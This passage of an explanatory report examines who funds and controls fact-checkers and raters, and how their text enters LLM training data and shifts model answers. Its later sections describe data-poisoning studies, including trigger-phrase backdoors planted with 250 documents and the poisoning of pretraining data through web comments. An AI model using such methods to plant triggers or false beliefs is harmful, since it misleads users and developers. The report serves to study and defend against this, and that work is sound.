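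This is more useful than a "state media" label because it separates paying for a newsroom from running it. But editorial control is hard to observe. State Media Monitor relies on laws, officials' statements, press and academic reports, and interviews, and it analyses the outlet's content only in some places. Captured private media are the hardest to document. The project's example is Hungary, where the government reportedly controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation.

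The categories don't show whether an outlet's statements are true, and they aren't designed to detect an owner who is loyal to a party but has no link to the state. A fact-checking unit inside a ministry may not be listed. Entries also go out of date. Of the 601 outlets on the 2024 list, 14 changed category that year, only two for the better, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Government-controlled media dominates around the world, says new report* (2024).

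### Hard cases

Many independent newsrooms take public money. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *State-controlled media* does not call the BBC or Canada's CBC state-controlled, because both keep their editorial freedom. For a smaller fact-checker with a government grant, it helps to ask whether the government could cancel the grant after a verdict it dislikes, and whether the fact-checker has ever published such a verdict.

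A missing funding page should count against a fact-checker, and a declared grant should only prompt further questions. A procedure that counted every declared grant as a fault and ignored missing accounts would reward secrecy. In October 2026 several media outlets used the published accounts of Faktoje, an Albanian fact-checker, to question its independence. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) defends Faktoje, which is a member of the network. Asking about a fact-checker's funding is legitimate, but the network makes a good point that people who mount such campaigns rarely disclose their own funding.

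A partisan news outlet can own a fact-checker that follows good procedures. Check Your Fact belongs to the Daily Caller, a conservative American site, and the IFCN has accepted it as a signatory. Its owner's politics are a reason to compare how it treats similar claims by Republicans and Democrats. The same comparison would make sense for a left-wing magazine's fact-checking desk.

Government fact-checking services can be accurate even when the truth is awkward for the government. After the US presidential election of November 2020, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used its "Rumor Control" page to rebut claims of vote-rigging that President Trump was promoting. Trump dismissed the agency's director that month. The agency would score poorly on ownership and appointments, yet it contradicted the head of its own government. Appointments still belong among the criteria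 because the dismissal would have given the next director reason to be more careful.

Commercial raters such as NewsGuard, which scores news sites out of 100, are funded by customers rather than a sponsor. NewsGuard received a $750,000 Pentagon contract in 2021, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*. In 2025 NewsGuard told a Senate subcommittee that it had "zero U.S. government funding". Both statements could be true if the contract had ended or if NewsGuard does not count a sale as funding, but an assessment of its independence should mention the contract either way. The contract does not prove that the government controls NewsGuard. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, partly because the complaint did not adequately allege that the government controlled NewsGuard's decisions.

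### The charge of political bias

Russian officials and American politicians both accuse Western fact-checkers and raters of bias. On the Russian side, GFCN participants have argued that Western media standards still dominate postcolonial countries, according to the Global Digital Forum's *GFCN Experts*. It is fair to ask who sets the standards, and the IFCN is run from the United States, although it has signatories in 57 countries. But the complaint includes no examples of wrong verdicts.

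American critics offer more specific evidence. In *Liberals at Politifact Are Not 'Calm' Or 'Independent' Fact Checkers*, an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, Graham (2026) points to disparities in PolitiFact's ratings. An earlier NewsBusters study, *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023), found that NewsGuard rated liberal outlets 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative newspaper, counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who gave to Republicans.

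NewsGuard (2024) replied that Fox News scored higher than the left-leaning MSNBC, and the conservative *Washington Examiner* higher than *The New York Times*. These examples rule out a policy of marking down every conservative outlet, but they don't explain the average gap. The gap is ambiguous, like Lesk Facts' 4%. It could come from biased raters, real differences in accuracy, or the critics' choice of outlets. A better test would have a politically mixed panel rate the same articles with the outlets' names removed. The staff's donations are evidence of their politics, which might affect their ratings, but don't show that a particular rating is wrong.

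Brendan Carr, now chair of the Federal Communications Commission, complained in 2024 that NewsGuard rated Chinese state propaganda as more credible than some American publications. The Free Beacon later reported scores of 44.5 for the state-owned *China Daily* and 20 for Newsmax, a conservative American outlet. Most of the difference comes from one pass-or-fail criterion, worth 22 points, which *China Daily* passed and Newsmax failed. A site fails it by publishing so much false or egregiously misleading content that visitors risk being significantly misled.

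Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon that *China Daily* did not publish false claims often enough to fail. He also said that NewsGuard treats a claim as false only when clear evidence contradicts it, and conceded that some of the site's false claims might go undetected because China controls information so tightly. This rule is reasonable for judging a single claim, but it makes the total score least informative where a government can suppress the evidence. This may be a bigger problem for model developers than American partisanship.

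Political alignment is also missing from NewsGuard's criteria. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) reports that experts and ordinary users often consider it, and suggests that raters leave it out because they have a business interest in appearing neutral. NewsGuard does penalise outlets for not disclosing their perspective, which is partly why it took 12.5 points off the Free Beacon's score over its handling of opinion.

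Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, reports that the IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, said at the network's June 2026 conference that fact-checkers had faced accusations of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair and nonpartisan". Her statement expresses good faith but doesn't measure anything. Molloy (2026), in *Ten Years After “Post-Truth,” Fact-Checking Is “Censorship”*, argues that people who are fact-checked adopted the word "censorship" because it worked. Molloy may be right, but a politician with a motive to attack fact-checkers can still be right about a particular verdict.

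Some of those who accuse fact-checkers of bias also have power over them. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded extensive records from NewsGuard, and it later approved an advertising merger on terms that effectively barred the merged company from using NewsGuard's media ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026. The FTC dropped its demand in April, after imposing similar terms on three more advertising groups (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). A judge refused to suspend the FTC's measures, and NewsGuard's appeal was heard in October (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The case is unlikely to settle whether the ratings are biased, because NewsGuard (2026), which calls them non-partisan, argues in its complaint that the FTC's conduct would be unconstitutional even if they were partisan.

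The argument over American outlets may matter less for language models than critics fear. Skibinski says AI companies license only NewsGuard's data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they do not train models on NewsGuard data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond.

### What affiliation predicts

The Free Beacon's dispute over its own rating shows why evidence from an interested source should still be considered. In its entry on the newspaper, NewsGuard had accused it of occasionally publishing false information. NewsGuard's only example was an article saying that a voter-registration charity had worked with Epic Systems, a medical-records company. The newspaper obviously wanted the accusation removed, but it also produced pages from the website of the charity's parent organisation that supported the article. NewsGuard deleted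 the passage without conceding a factual error.

Affiliation is best used to predict where a fact-checker will err and in whose favour. Lesk Facts is likely to err in the council's favour on water quality and council spending, but it has no obvious reason to mislead anyone about phone scams. If it ruled that the council had hidden a bad lead reading, that verdict would deserve more confidence than usual, because it would go against the sponsor's interest.

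None of this shows whether a particular verdict is right. A reader who doesn't know who funds Lesk Facts could still notice that it relied on readings from the plant, not the taps, but knowing the funder gives the reader a reason to look for such a flaw.

### Three examples

The table applies the seven items to the GFCN, India's PIB Fact Check and PolitiFact.

| | GFCN | PIB Fact Check | PolitiFact |
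|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | State news agency TASS and two bodies linked to ANO Dialog founded it | Indian government's publicity office | Poynter Institute, a nonprofit that also runs the IFCN |
| Funding | Undisclosed membership fees; other income unclear | Central government | Has a public page on who pays for it |
| Appointments | Presumably the founders | Government | Poynter |
| Power over others' speech | None itself, but members must obey Russian law on "false" war reporting | No power over platforms since a court struck down the 2023 rule | No legal power; Meta used its ratings in the US until 2025 |
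| Method | Has a code, which some articles break | Consults the ministry concerned | Publishes its method |
| Corrections | Critics report undisclosed edits | Unclear | Public corrections page |
| Verdicts against sponsor | None known | No published count | Few relevant cases, since Poynter is rarely the subject |

The Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN) does badly on almost every criterion. Media Bias/Fact Check reports undisclosed edits in its entry on the network, and anyone can check this report against archived copies. A developer should not rely on the GFCN's verdicts about Russia, Ukraine or Russia's accusers without independent evidence. But if the network identified an old flood photograph and linked to the original, the developer could check that verdict using the link alone.

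PIB Fact Check is just as clearly state-backed. A developer could still use its verdicts on job adverts, but treat its verdict on an investigation of a ministry as the ministry's reply.

PolitiFact has no government or party owner, so counting verdicts against its sponsor would reveal little. Critics accuse its staff of favouring Democrats, and the way to test that is to compare how it treats similar claims from both parties. It does have a clear interest in one subject, fact-checking itself. For example, Jacobson, a PolitiFact journalist, reported on the June conference, which PolitiFact's owner organises.

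## How to find fact-check text in training data and measure its effect

Knowing who funds Lesk Facts helps a developer decide which of its verdicts to doubt, but it doesn't show whether a model was trained on those verdicts or whether they changed its answers. A developer can look for the text in training data in three practical ways.

| Method | What it requires | What a positive result proves | What a negative result leaves open |
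|---|---|---|---|
| Count a domain's pages in Common Crawl | The archive's public index | A crawler saved something from those addresses | Copies on other sites, and pages that developers' own crawlers collected |
| Match word sequences against a training set | A copy of the training set | The set contains the text, or text from a shared source | Reworded or translated versions, and other developers' data |
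| Give a model the start of an article and compare its continuation with the original | Access to the model, ideally before its chat training | The model very probably trained on the text or a copy, if the wording is hard to guess | Text that the model learned from but can't recite |

Even a clear positive result shows only that the training data contains the text. Measuring the text's effect requires a comparison, such as one between models trained with and without it.

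### Counting pages in Common Crawl

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) found that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site by November 2025, compared with 37 pages a year earlier. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish Russian state media. Its English-language site is easy to crawl because the robots.txt file links to a sitemap, a directory of the site's pages.

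DFRLab concludes that this material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but a page count can't show that. A monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one crawl. These pages could make up a far higher share of the text on a narrow subject, but developers also discard most of each crawl.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text in reader comments gets through the cleaning of web pages for training data. The researchers replaced the comments on archived pages with test text, then ran the pages through the cleaning steps behind Dolma 3, an open training set. Of the pages whose test text survived extraction, 28.8% passed rule-based filters for things like length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed an English-language filter, and 47.1% of the pages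 still left passed a quality filter. Together, these rates mean that 5.5% of the pages whose test text survived extraction passed every filter.

A page in English would presumably pass the language filter, so its chance of surviving would be nearer 28.8% × 47.1%, or about one in seven. At that rate, 27 of Lesk Facts' 200 articles would survive. This is a rough estimate, because a fact-checking site differs from a page with comments and every developer filters differently.

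DFRLab also found no trace of articles from two influence operations in the model it tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. One was Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from the operation's site RRN during 2023, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the text. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

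The other was Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms whose sites carry Chinese state media content. The reason is that the sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty page templates. Press releases on the same sites don't depend on JavaScript, and the model reproduced one, which advertised a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War, almost word for word. Anyone who counts a fact-checker's pages should therefore open a sample of them to see whether the articles are there.

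### Matching word sequences

A domain count misses every copy on a site that nobody thought to look up. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies that Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026.

For their first study, they collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a search limited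 to such domains would have missed most of them.

The researchers set the bar for a match using five-word sequences. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, the similarity score is

similarity = (sequences in both documents) / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

and a score of 0.2 or more counts as a match. Suppose a Lesk Facts article has 400 five-word sequences. A blog that copies it whole into a page with 1,600 sequences scores 400/√(400 × 1,600), or 0.5. A post of 400 sequences that reuses 60 of them scores 0.15 and doesn't count.

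Waight and colleagues note that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one. But that ratio compares copies found anywhere on the web with pages from a single domain. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to one, which is still large.

Fact-checks pose an extra problem because they quote the claims they examine. A search for the Lesk Facts article could match the *Lesk Courier*'s original report, which contains the same sentences about lead. Removing quotations first and matching only the fact-checker's own explanation and verdict would be safer. Matching also fails when developers use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, about two-thirds of planted claims survived such rewriting, but in different words.

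### Giving a model the start of an article

In January 2023 RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published an article promoting a false Kremlin claim about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence, the model produced the rest nearly verbatim, which is strong evidence that Meta's training data contained the article or a copy. The test doesn't show whether the model would present the claim as true, because a base model, one without chat training, will continue almost any text in the style of its opening.

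Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its pages and more than a year before the GFCN's site opened. DFRLab therefore couldn't test for Pravda articles, and the model can't be used to find the GFCN's. Researchers could use it to look for text from War on Fakes, which dates from 2022.

The second study by Waight and colleagues used a similar method on commercial models. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether its continuation was close to the real one. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text no more often than the state phrases. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the others, which suggests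 that the models weren't simply guessing stock expressions common in official Chinese.

A developer who tries this on a fact-checker needs a similar safeguard, such as including articles that the same outlet published after the model's training data ended. The model can't have seen those, so its success rate on them shows how often it succeeds by guessing. Failing the test doesn't prove that a model never trained on the outlet's articles. Models memorise text mainly when it recurs, and the GFCN has published very little, so a model could train on all of it and still be unable to recite any.

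### Whether state text changes a model's answers

In their third study, Waight and colleagues measured the effect of training data by further training Llama 2 13b, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained each version on one of three kinds of document: news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general Chinese web text. Then they gave every version the same English chat training and asked it about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the original model's answer. If there were no difference, it would judge about 50% of the answers more favourable.

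After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the score was almost 80% for questions in Chinese. After 64,000, the model answered "Is China an autocracy?" by saying that China was a democratic country. The version trained on general web text still called China an autocracy, although its answers overall had also become more favourable. Some of the change therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind, and scripted news added to it.

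Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to draw on, and it was trained on the 6,400 new articles last, when training tends to have a stronger effect. The result therefore doesn't show that the same number of articles could sway a commercial chatbot. The researchers describe it as showing a plausible mechanism. They measured favourability, which isn't the same as error.

The fourth study looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers to hide which language each came from, and had nine assistants choose the answer more favourable to China. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions that weren't about China. With a model as the judge, the figure was 88.2% for Claude Opus and 84.0% for GPT-4o. A fifth study found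 the same pattern with questions that real users had asked.

State control may not be the only explanation, because people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, whatever their government does. The sixth study addresses this with 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. The pattern didn't hold when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, so it isn't just that some languages produce more favourable answers in general. This is still a correlation, and it could arise without propaganda if countries with a freer press publish more criticism of their governments.

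These audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, has since described a replication on current models. Across 38 countries, press freedom and favourable answers had a very strong negative correlation (−0.89). Every model tested still gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed far more of the memorised phrases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable of nine in both languages. Its result is harder to interpret because its developer may also have adjusted it after pretraining to suit the Chinese government.

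None of the six studies measured the effect of fact-checks separately from that of other text. Their results make it likely that a government's rebuttals affect models if enough sites copy them, as Chinese sites copy official news, but they don't show that a few dozen articles on one site would have any effect.

### Whether fact-checks help models reject falsehoods

The most direct evidence about fact-checks is encouraging. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* (Wack et al., 2026) tested four leading models on 63 fabricated stories from eight known influence operations. Across 2,268 responses, the models rejected the fabrications 81% of the time, repeated the disinformation 3% of the time, and gave answers that would have left a user unsure whether the story was true 16% of the time. They rejected 93% of the time when at least one IFCN-certified organisation had debunked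 the story, and 76% of the time when none had.

The 2,268 responses cover 63 stories, with 36 responses each. Responses about the same story are likely to resemble one another, so there are fewer independent cases than responses. Judging from the published percentages, fact-checkers had debunked fewer than a third of the stories, probably about 19. The 93% therefore depends on a small group of stories, and a few unusual ones could change it.

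Wack and colleagues argue that even one fact-check can turn a model's hedged answer into a clear rejection. But fact-checkers tend to pick stories that have spread widely, and newspapers write about the same ones. A model might therefore reject a famous fake because it learned from dozens of news reports, and the fact-check might have added nothing.

Some invented numbers show how far coverage alone could go. Suppose models reject 95% of widely covered fabrications and 70% of obscure ones, and fact-checks make no difference. If 92% of the debunked stories were widely covered, but only 24% of the others, the results would be

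debunked stories: 0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 70% = 93%

other stories: 0.24 × 95% + 0.76 × 70% = 76%

which are exactly the reported figures. The two groups would have to differ a great deal in coverage for this to work, so it may not be the whole explanation. There are other candidates, though. Fact-checkers may prefer stories that are easy to disprove, and an older story has had more time to attract both a fact-check and other corrections.

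The wording of the answers is better evidence. In an exploratory analysis, Wack and colleagues found that models repeated specific vocabulary from published corrections when those corrections were available during training. Extra news coverage wouldn't obviously produce this repetition unless the reporters had quoted the fact-checkers. Fact-checks probably help, but the 17-point gap is a poor estimate of how much.

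A stronger test would follow the same stories across successive versions of a model. Suppose the rejection rate rises by 20 percentage points for stories that fact-checkers debunked between two training cut-off dates, and by 5 points for similar stories that nobody debunked. The 15-point difference would be a fair estimate of the effect of the fact-checks and any news coverage they prompted.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which researchers gave models summaries of PolitiFact articles along with the question. The best macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each type of verdict equal weight, was 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. This improvement came from supplied text, which a model can follow without having learned anything. A model that follows accurate summaries this closely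 might also follow inaccurate ones.

### Whether a false fact-check would work as well

No published experiment seems to have trained one model on false fact-checks and another on accurate ones, so any answer is an inference.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports the closest test, which used real Facebook posts stating that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over a range of fire-related matters and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained versions of the open model Qwen3.5 on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Of the 36 answers from the model trained on the false posts, 15 included an assertion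 that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on the neutral text.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a developer who searched for it would have missed more than half of them. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described the people as arrested for arson. The models then made the false claim in 58.3% of their responses. This is the part of the study most relevant to affiliated fact-checkers, because the Lesk Facts article also combines accurate readings from the treatment plant with a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

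A model can learn a false account from a fairly small amount of text, and the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on the text being true. If models pick up the vocabulary of accurate corrections, they can presumably pick up the vocabulary of inaccurate ones too.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. News reports and other fact-checks usually support accurate verdicts and contradict false ones. In the bushfire experiment, the false passages made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than any fact-checker's share of the web. The negation experiments described earlier also suggest that a model might learn the claim but not the verdict.

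A false fact-check most likely has little effect on what a model says about a well-reported subject, such as the killings in Bucha, and a larger effect when almost nobody else has covered the subject. Researchers could test this by inventing a dozen local scandals, writing accurate and false fact-checks of each, and varying how many ordinary news reports accompany them in the training text.

### What the 250-document study found

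*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to compromise a model. The study wasn't about beliefs, but people who worry about propaganda in training data often cite it. DFRLab, for example, cites it as evidence about the answers that models give.

The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a short piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. 250 documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The models behaved normally when the phrase was absent, so a user who asked about Ukraine would not have noticed the attack.

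Surprisingly, the number of documents needed didn't grow with the size of the model, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. But a trigger phrase, unlike a claim about a real event, probably has no competing text in the training data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents, and they didn't test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

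Other experiments tried to change what models assert without a trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted conversations with false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas, and the resulting bias survived chat training. The planted text made up 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document study, 0.1% would be about 620 times as much text as the 250 documents. However, Zhang and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount that would change a model's assertions.

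Graf and colleagues tested smaller amounts of planted text, using comparisons such as Citroën against Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up 0.001% of the training data raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. By a rough calculation, that is about 520,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), not much more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents. After chat training, the difference from a clean model was only 2.3 points. A small amount of repetitive text can shift a model on a narrow question of opinion before chat training, but most of that shift may be gone by the time people use it.

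### Whether retraining is the only remedy

The evidence doesn't support DFRLab's claim that once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". Retraining on filtered data is the most thorough remedy, and a developer about to train a new model anyway should filter the data first.

Ordinary later training can remove some effects unintentionally, but not reliably. It did so in the experiments by Graf and colleagues, and Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. But when Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities and then continued training on text that left those countries out, the false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts.

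More targeted methods exist. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) flipped more than 55% of a model's answers by continuing its training on text that was at least half misinformation. They then reversed up to 56.8% of the effect by patching, or overwriting some of the model's internal values. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning models on known falsehoods that are labelled as false. The idea is attractive, but the result depends on whose verdicts are used as labels, as with the labelled datasets described earlier. The negation experiments are another reason to test the method carefully before using it.

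The obvious remedy is to train the model on the correct facts, and Tian and Rizoiu tested how well that works. They questioned the trained model directly and also tested it with a game. In the game, a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cards, based on the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. If the model has learned the capital, its answers should lead the rule to the right card.

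When false capitals had replaced the true ones in the earlier training, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but led to the right card in only 10.8% of games, which is no better than chance. Models that had received the same correction without the false training led to the right card in 88.4% of games. When the false statements had appeared beside true ones, the figure after correction was 82.7%. Absorbed fact-checks probably resemble this last case, because a false verdict on the web seldom replaces all the accurate reporting.

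A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model a reliable page when a user asks about the subject, which is often the quickest fix. Asking the original question again is a weak test of any of these methods. For Port Lesk, a better test would include questions that depend on the answer, such as whether a family with a newborn in an old house should buy a water filter.

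## How to test which sources a model believes

Giving a model a reliable page helps only if its answer follows that page rather than the other search results. A source-swap test measures how much the answer depends on the names attached to the pages. The tester shows the model two statements that can't both be true, attributes each to a different source, and records which one the answer repeats. The tester then swaps the names and asks again. Because the statements stay the same, any consistent difference comes from the names. Researchers call a tendency to favour one source's statements a source preference.

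### The preference rate

preference rate for X over Y = (answers that follow X's statement) / (answers that follow either statement)

Suppose a tester writes 100 pairs of conflicting statements about Port Lesk, such as that its water tower opened in 1962 and that it opened in 1964. Each pair has an original and an altered copy. In the first round, the tester names Lesk Facts, the council's site, as the source of every original and the *Lesk Courier* as the source of every altered copy. The model repeats the original 90 times. In the second round, the tester swaps the sources, and the model repeats the original 60 times and the altered copy, now attributed to Lesk Facts, 40 times. It followed Lesk Facts in 90 + 40 = 130 of 200 answers, so the preference rate is 65%.

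The first round alone would have given a rate of 90%. But the model favoured the originals regardless of the source, perhaps because they sounded more natural, and the swap cancels out that preference. If the names had no effect, the model would repeat the original equally often in both rounds, say 75 times out of 100, and the rate would be (75 + 25)/200 = 50%.

Other causes can distort the rate. Models often favour an option because of its position, so each pair should appear in both orders. Running the pairs without names shows how strongly the model leans towards the originals. Pairing each source with an unnamed one shows whether a high rate reflects belief in Lesk Facts or doubt about the *Courier*. Invented facts prevent the model from answering from memory, and invented source names let the tester compare a typical ministry with a typical newspaper without the influence of a real one's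 reputation. The dates in each pair should also match, because *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models follow recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability.

Tests that use real facts also need to control for ordinary mistakes, which can otherwise look like deference to a source. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) counts a model as following a source into error only if the model had answered correctly before the source appeared.

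### Official sources and repeated text

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ran this kind of test on 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They invented the sources, as well as 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about made-up subjects such as people, buildings and events. The facts were in tables, so writing style couldn't affect the result. They measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer, which picks up shifts too small to change the answer.

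Every model favoured a statement with a named source over one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

The researchers matched the agencies to the questions. A fact about a person, for instance, might come from a civil registry, which is a sensible authority on dates of birth. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would believe a health ministry's fact-check over a newspaper's report on the ministry's own failures.

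Repetition also easily overturned the preference for government. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, an average shift of 30 percentage points. When two users had a table each, the shift was 34 points. But when a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the government's table stayed ahead. The models responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of people behind it. A GFCN article that TASS and several other sites reprint could therefore outweigh a single page from a better source.

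Telling models to assess credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B and instructing it to consider credibility together cut the effect by up to 79.2%, and the model kept most of its original preferences. However, these tests used identical copies, while copies on the web are often reworded or translated.

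Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one shown in the swap test. Asking a chatbot whether it trusts the GFCN is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it does.

### What models have learned about real outlets

A test of what a model has learned about a real outlet has to use the outlet's real name, not an invented one. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4. One experiment used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. For each event, the model chose one of three articles. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or moved them to different articles.

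Moving outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and a right-leaning article was chosen more often when it carried one of those outlets' names. Larger models had stronger preferences, while smaller models from the same developers chose much more evenly. A model can choose an article without believing it, and the experiment didn't measure whether the favoured outlets were more accurate.

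One outlet in the study was a fact-checker, Associated Press Fact Check. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred it in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% that used its X handle, @apfactcheck. The model apparently didn't connect the handle with the organisation. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this kind of weakness.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found similar preferences in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the outlet's name at the top, and asked the models whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds of "Yes" over "No" were about 550 to 1 for *The New York Times* and 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The model's ranking of eight outlets largely matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

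Next they varied the evidence in the articles. On average, an article with anonymous sources and sensational wording still got a "Yes" under a reputable outlet's name, and a well-sourced article got a "No" under a disreputable one. The outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the evidence did. It also outweighed the evidence in four of the six other models they tested. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could distinguish good sourcing from bad. When it was asked only whether the article cited specific sources, its answer depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet.

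But the main question was about the source, and a human reader would also be right to rely heavily on the name to answer it. The result would be more worrying if the question had been whether the article's central claim was true.

To find where the preference arises, Liao and Cao copied internal values from a run with one outlet's name into a run with another's. Copying made little difference in about the first 60% of the model's 28 layers, then began to change the answer at layers 19 to 21. The model seems to retrieve an outlet's reputation from its weights, much as it retrieves other facts. The weights may hold almost nothing about the GFCN, which is new and has published little, so the words in its name could matter more.

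### Whether instructions help

Khan and colleagues told the models not to favour any outlet, but this made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Liao and Cao instead gave an instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, which reduced the outlet's influence by 89%. Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 Nano choose between sellers on Amazon. Telling it to prioritise price made it choose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Instructions may work better when they give the model something to judge by other than the source's name, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

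An affiliated fact-check may be the only relevant page on an obscure claim. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested how models of that time handled this situation. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. In one task, the model received 15 irrelevant documents and a single unreliable one that answered the question. The prompt told it to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if it had nothing better. GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini answered anyway in 96–100% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 37–71%, depending on the type of document.

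The models did far better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. o4-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, was wrong in 1–7% of these cases, and GPT-4o, which doesn't, was wrong in 10–34%. But when o4-mini summarized a reliable and an unreliable document together, 24–79% of its summaries included information from the unreliable one.

A model can identify a source as weak and still use it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a piece of fan fiction as not a factual source in its reasoning, then included a grant programme from the story in its summary.

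### Tests on newer models

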